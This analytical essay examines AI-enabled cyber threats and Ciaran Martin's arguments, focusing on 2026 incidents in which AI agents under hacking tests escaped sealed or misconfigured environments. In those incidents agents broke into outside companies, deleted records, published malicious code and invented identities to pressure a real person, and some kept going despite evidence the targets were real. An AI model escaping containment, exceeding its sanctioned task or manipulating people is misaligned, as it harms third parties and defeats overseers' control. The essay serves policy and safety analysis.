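Horne's November 2026 warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents relied more on the number of flaws. He pointed out that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These figures can support either side, because a patch protects those who install it but also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against those who haven't. The NCSC had told organisations that spring to get ready for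 a wave of patches, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026).

The NCSC's December post on a "major step change" in offensive capability relied on tests, chiefly Zero Energy. Tests give the earliest warning, but they are the weakest evidence of harm. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, describes one argument sceptics make, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That shows that a high score does not immediately lead to damage, but it is weaker evidence of what happens once attackers have had time to build tools around such models.

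The NCSC wrote in December that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to KBY Technologies, it advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

That advice is hard to reconcile with Chismon's point that somebody has to weigh each change to a live system. A hospital that installs every patch within hours will sometimes break something. The NCSC's best answer is to have fewer systems that need patching that quickly, by disconnecting whatever doesn't have to be on the internet and replacing old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

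So far the attacks fit Martin's claim in a narrow sense. The attackers behind the rise since September used old weaknesses, not the feared "vulnpocalypse" of new ones found by AI. This is still not very good news for defenders, because it means that AI can increase the number of attacks without any new flaws, and the proviso that owners must act on warnings is not being met.

The NCSC nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they control their own systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour, though it added that this advantage "is not a given". Large technology companies can make good use of it, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is more pessimistic about organisations that run old software and install patches slowly, because cheaper attacks make them worthwhile targets for criminals. In 2025 the NCSC similarly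 predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

The guest commentary for RUSI argues that if both sides can find flaws with comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the help of insiders. An established intelligence service is much better placed than a ransomware gang to recruit an insider.

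The British government is trying to help the organisations that are falling behind. A pilot called Project DROMOS used advanced AI to search government networks and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that security companies and open-source developers will help to build. That phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks, so organisations will still have to install their own patches.

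## Is the fear of AI hacking running ahead of the evidence?

Martin thinks that companies are less likely to do dull work such as patching if the warnings they hear are about catastrophe. He uses "hype" to mean talk that makes the danger seem so large or strange that an ordinary company can't see how to respond. In the June 2025 Computer Weekly interview in which he called the old warnings "infantilising", he also complained about hype over "big red buttons" that can bring down planes. He predicts cheaper attacks, a less exciting prospect that companies can prepare for.

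Soon after the 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer, Martin asked a security conference in London, "Is your company enriching uranium?", TechInformed reported. Few organisations need to fear an operation like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Martin wanted each organisation to work out who would attack it and what they would be after, because a provincial solicitor has different enemies from a large law firm that advises sanctioned oligarchs. He thought people had "obsessed over power grids", which take years of effort and a lot of luck to bring down, while ordinary criminals had hit Colonial Pipeline with off-the-shelf tools.

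This is good advice for a single company, but it misses risks that companies share. Martin himself said at the same event that Britain can cope if one food retailer goes down but not if they all do, and that if attacks keep getting cheaper, the country will have to think about resilience nationally. A shop may be right that no hostile state is interested in it and still depend on the same supplier as its competitors. Somebody has to warn about that kind of risk, though the warning will sound remote to most people who hear it.

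He has given governments similar advice. In a 2023 Sydney Morning Herald article about the film *Oppenheimer*, listed by the Blavatnik School of Government, he proposed that they tackle the risks of AI one by one instead of sowing panic. But a speaker has little control over the tone in which a warning is reported. The same list includes a Daily Star report of one of his own warnings, under a headline about AI fakes and lies that "will destroy society".

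### The targets of his satire

Security people call alarm that helps to sell products "FUD", short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Martin (2026) explained the term in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, a spoof newsletter he published on 2 September. The title is a pun on "frontier AI", the industry's name for the most capable models.

One of the warnings Martin criticised was a letter from more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026) reports that the companies told organisations on 27 August that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical services. Martin noted that OpenAI, which led the letter, was at the same time publishing a report on how its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

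The letter's forecast of "only months" was reasonable, although the letter fits the definition of FUD well. Some of the companies that signed it sell security products, and others sell the models that create the problem. But people with nothing to sell largely agree with the warning. Within about three months, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and described a "major step change" in what the newest models can do.

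Martin also called the phrase "machine speed attacks" gibberish. The phrase is vague, since a defender can't work out how to stop an attack from its speed alone. But speed still matters, because a company that checks its alerts once a day would have missed the fastest of the Artex attacks.

His other criticisms have less to do with selling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Martin complained that nobody with cyber security experience had contributed to its report. He also mocked Anthropic for promising to run its tests by default in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. He wrote that people who study malicious software started doing this around 2009 to 2011.

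These complaints about competence are in tension with the complaint about exaggeration. If AI companies are some 15 years behind on a basic precaution, there is more reason to worry about their models. Martin's response is that the worry is justified but misclassified. He wrote that the issue was accountability for products and services, and that calling it a cyber security challenge excused the companies.

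### Malicious hackers and uncontrolled agents

Martin developed this in his essay of 10 September by separating two questions he thinks people often conflate. One is what malicious hackers can do with AI, and whether defenders can stop them. The other is what happens when developers lose control of their own agents. In the first case, a gang might direct an agent to break into the dental clinic and lock the patient records. In the second, a developer might be testing an agent's hacking skills on a made-up clinic when the agent gets out and breaks into the real one.

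In Martin's account, Claude Mythos drew attention to hackers in the spring, and a series of accidents during tests then shifted it to AI agents. The companies running the tests were measuring how well their models could hack, so they had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

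| Developer of the model | Disclosed in 2026 | How the model reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | It escaped from a sealed test environment | Agents hacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | July and September | Misconfigured tests | Models broke into outside systems in four incidents |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in AISI's tests | August | AISI allowed access on purpose | Agents acted against real people and organisations |
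| Meta | August | A misconfigured test | A model broke into one company |
| Google | September | The same problem as at other companies | A model broke into three companies |

Google had been one of the last big developers not to have disclosed a security testing incident, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Its incident happened in May. The harm from these incidents was real but limited. One Anthropic model published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, and another deleted a real company's records. In AISI's tests, an agent invented online identities to put pressure on a real person.

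How often this happens depends heavily on the conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. By contrast, when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work, it found its four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those records probably came from ordinary work with no hacking task and no open connection. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

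Two of Martin's colleagues think the accidents deserve more attention than he had given them, and he wrote that their comments left him "very troubled". Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, said he worried more about misaligned AI (models that act against their developers' intentions) than about cyber crime. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford colleague who used to work at the White House, added that western states were using more AI in their own cyber operations and might not be able to control it.

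Tidy's ranking is hard to defend on the harm so far. The accidents affected a few organisations, while ransomware has probably killed hospital patients. He may still be right about the trend, because the agents are improving quickly and companies are giving them more to do.

Rosen's point is more difficult for Martin's theory, because Martin's second condition relies on the restraint of a few capable states. That restraint no longer protects anyone if a state hands an operation to an agent that goes beyond its orders. A criminal's agent could do the same. A gang that runs an open model without safeguards, connects it to the internet and tells it to break into something has recreated the conditions of AISI's tests, and its agent might then attack organisations the gang did not intend to target. The two questions are therefore harder to separate than Martin's essay implies.

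### Who is responsible when an agent breaks in?

Martin finds it absurd that anyone should have more to fear from models that law-abiding people built than from hostile states and criminals. He is cautious about whether that is true. But he thinks it would be an "insane position to be in", and avoidable. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

1. AI agents have no say in a conflict unless humans give them one.
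2. The companies that make the agents choose how to test and contain them.
3. Companies should be accountable for the products and services they provide.
4. So when an agent attacks somebody by accident, the problem is mainly one of accountability and not of cyber defence.

The third step is legal accountability, the ancient principle in the title of his essay. Under the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, a builder had to answer for a house that fell down. Martin accepts that many AI company leaders are acting in good faith, but he is tired of their letters asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences of their products. He wants their next letter to propose "an operationally and technically realistic framework for legal accountability" for what agents do.

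Others took a similar view of the accidents. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared them to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the developers for not having enough controls. Martin quoted an AI scientist in his satire who likened OpenAI to an airline that removes its anti-crash system, orders the autopilot to hit the ground and is then surprised by the crash.

Anthropic's own investigation complicates the first step. In July the company thought its incidents were close to operational failures, because the models kept describing the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. By September it instead blamed "biased reasoning", in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried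 on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Martin borrows the soldiers' saying that "the enemy has a vote", which means that a plan can fail because of what somebody else decides to do. By that standard the agents had a vote, though nobody meant to give them one. Martin could reply that they never chose a side. Anthropic found that its models stuck to their assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. That makes them look more like a dangerous product than an enemy, as his argument requires, but Anthropic can't fully predict what that product will do. Its checks before release had not led it to expect anything this serious.

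The second step is too simple as well. An outside partner built all four of the tests that went wrong at Anthropic. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out. AISI, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Each developer bears some responsibility because it chose to hand over a model without safeguards, but a court would have to divide the blame. A developer may have no control left over an open model that a stranger has downloaded and altered.

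The victim is in just as much danger when the developer is clearly to blame. The journalist Alexander Martin reported that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better security at the victims would have stopped some of these intrusions. Ciaran Martin is right that the clinic shouldn't have to suffer for a developer's carelessness, but it still needs to secure its systems, and the same measures keep out the gang. His conclusion also suits the security industry, in which he has business interests, because it means the accidents were someone else's failure.

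### Would legal liability prevent accidents?

Liability means that whoever causes damage has to pay for it. The payment comes after an accident, but the prospect of it can prevent accidents by changing how a company behaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sealing its tests properly would cost a developer £2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a £50 million accident from 10% to 1%. The expected damage would fall from £5 million a year to £500,000, which is well worth the cost. But if strangers suffer all the damage, the developer saves £2 million a year by leaving the tests improperly sealed. A law that makes it pay the victims gives it a reason to seal them.

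Suppose victims can trace only one accident in five to the developer. Sealing the tests would then save the developer only £900,000 a year in expected payments, less than the work costs. This worry is realistic, because Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August even with all the records, and a victim without them might never learn who broke in. Liability could make this worse, since a company that must pay for every accident it finds has less reason to look. A law would need to require developers to keep records and report what they find.

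Anthropic's actions after July give some support to both sides. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admitted that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Within about a month the company had paused its riskiest tests, built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen and asked its outside testers to isolate their tests by default. The precautions were available and quick to take, which supports Martin's charge of carelessness. But the company took them without a new liability law, probably because the incidents were embarrassing and alarming enough. Liability might have brought the same changes forward by a few months, before anyone was hurt.

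Liability would do less about the faults in the models. Anthropic tested its newer models in a simulated exercise that had no legitimate solution, and they still took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The company could not find a single root cause. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a developer spend more on research into these faults or delay a release, but nobody has a solution yet. Liability is also weakest against the largest accidents, the catastrophes that Martin's theory is about, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth.

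The most concrete version of his idea is a draft US law, the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the accidents of 2026 well. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

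Rules in advance also keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage, a point Martin made in 2025 about phones and other connected devices. Fixing vulnerabilities was expensive, and he said the telecoms industry had asked for regulation so that each company could be sure its competitors would pay for it too. AI companies face the same problem if careful testing means releasing a model later than a rival.

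Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, also wants to act before accidents happen. In a speech on 5 December, she said the peril from AI "is real" and told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption" (ABC News, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). She was worried about both rogue actors and capabilities that grow beyond human control, so her warning covers both of Martin's questions.

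Her warning isn't FUD in Martin's sense, because MI6 has no product to sell, though an intelligence agency benefits when governments take threats seriously. She has access to secret information that Martin no longer sees. But the report of her speech contains no new evidence of attacks, so outsiders can't check how much of the warning is based on past events. Martin has also expected disruption all along, although she went further than he does by calling some emerging risks "potentially catastrophic".

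Metreweli urged developers to open their laboratories to testing. Outside tests can reveal reckless behaviour that a developer has missed, as AISI's did with Mythos 5. But they also give more people access to a model without safeguards, and nearly all the accidents of 2026 began in a test that an outside organisation had built or run. More testing will make people safer only if the testers seal their test environments first.
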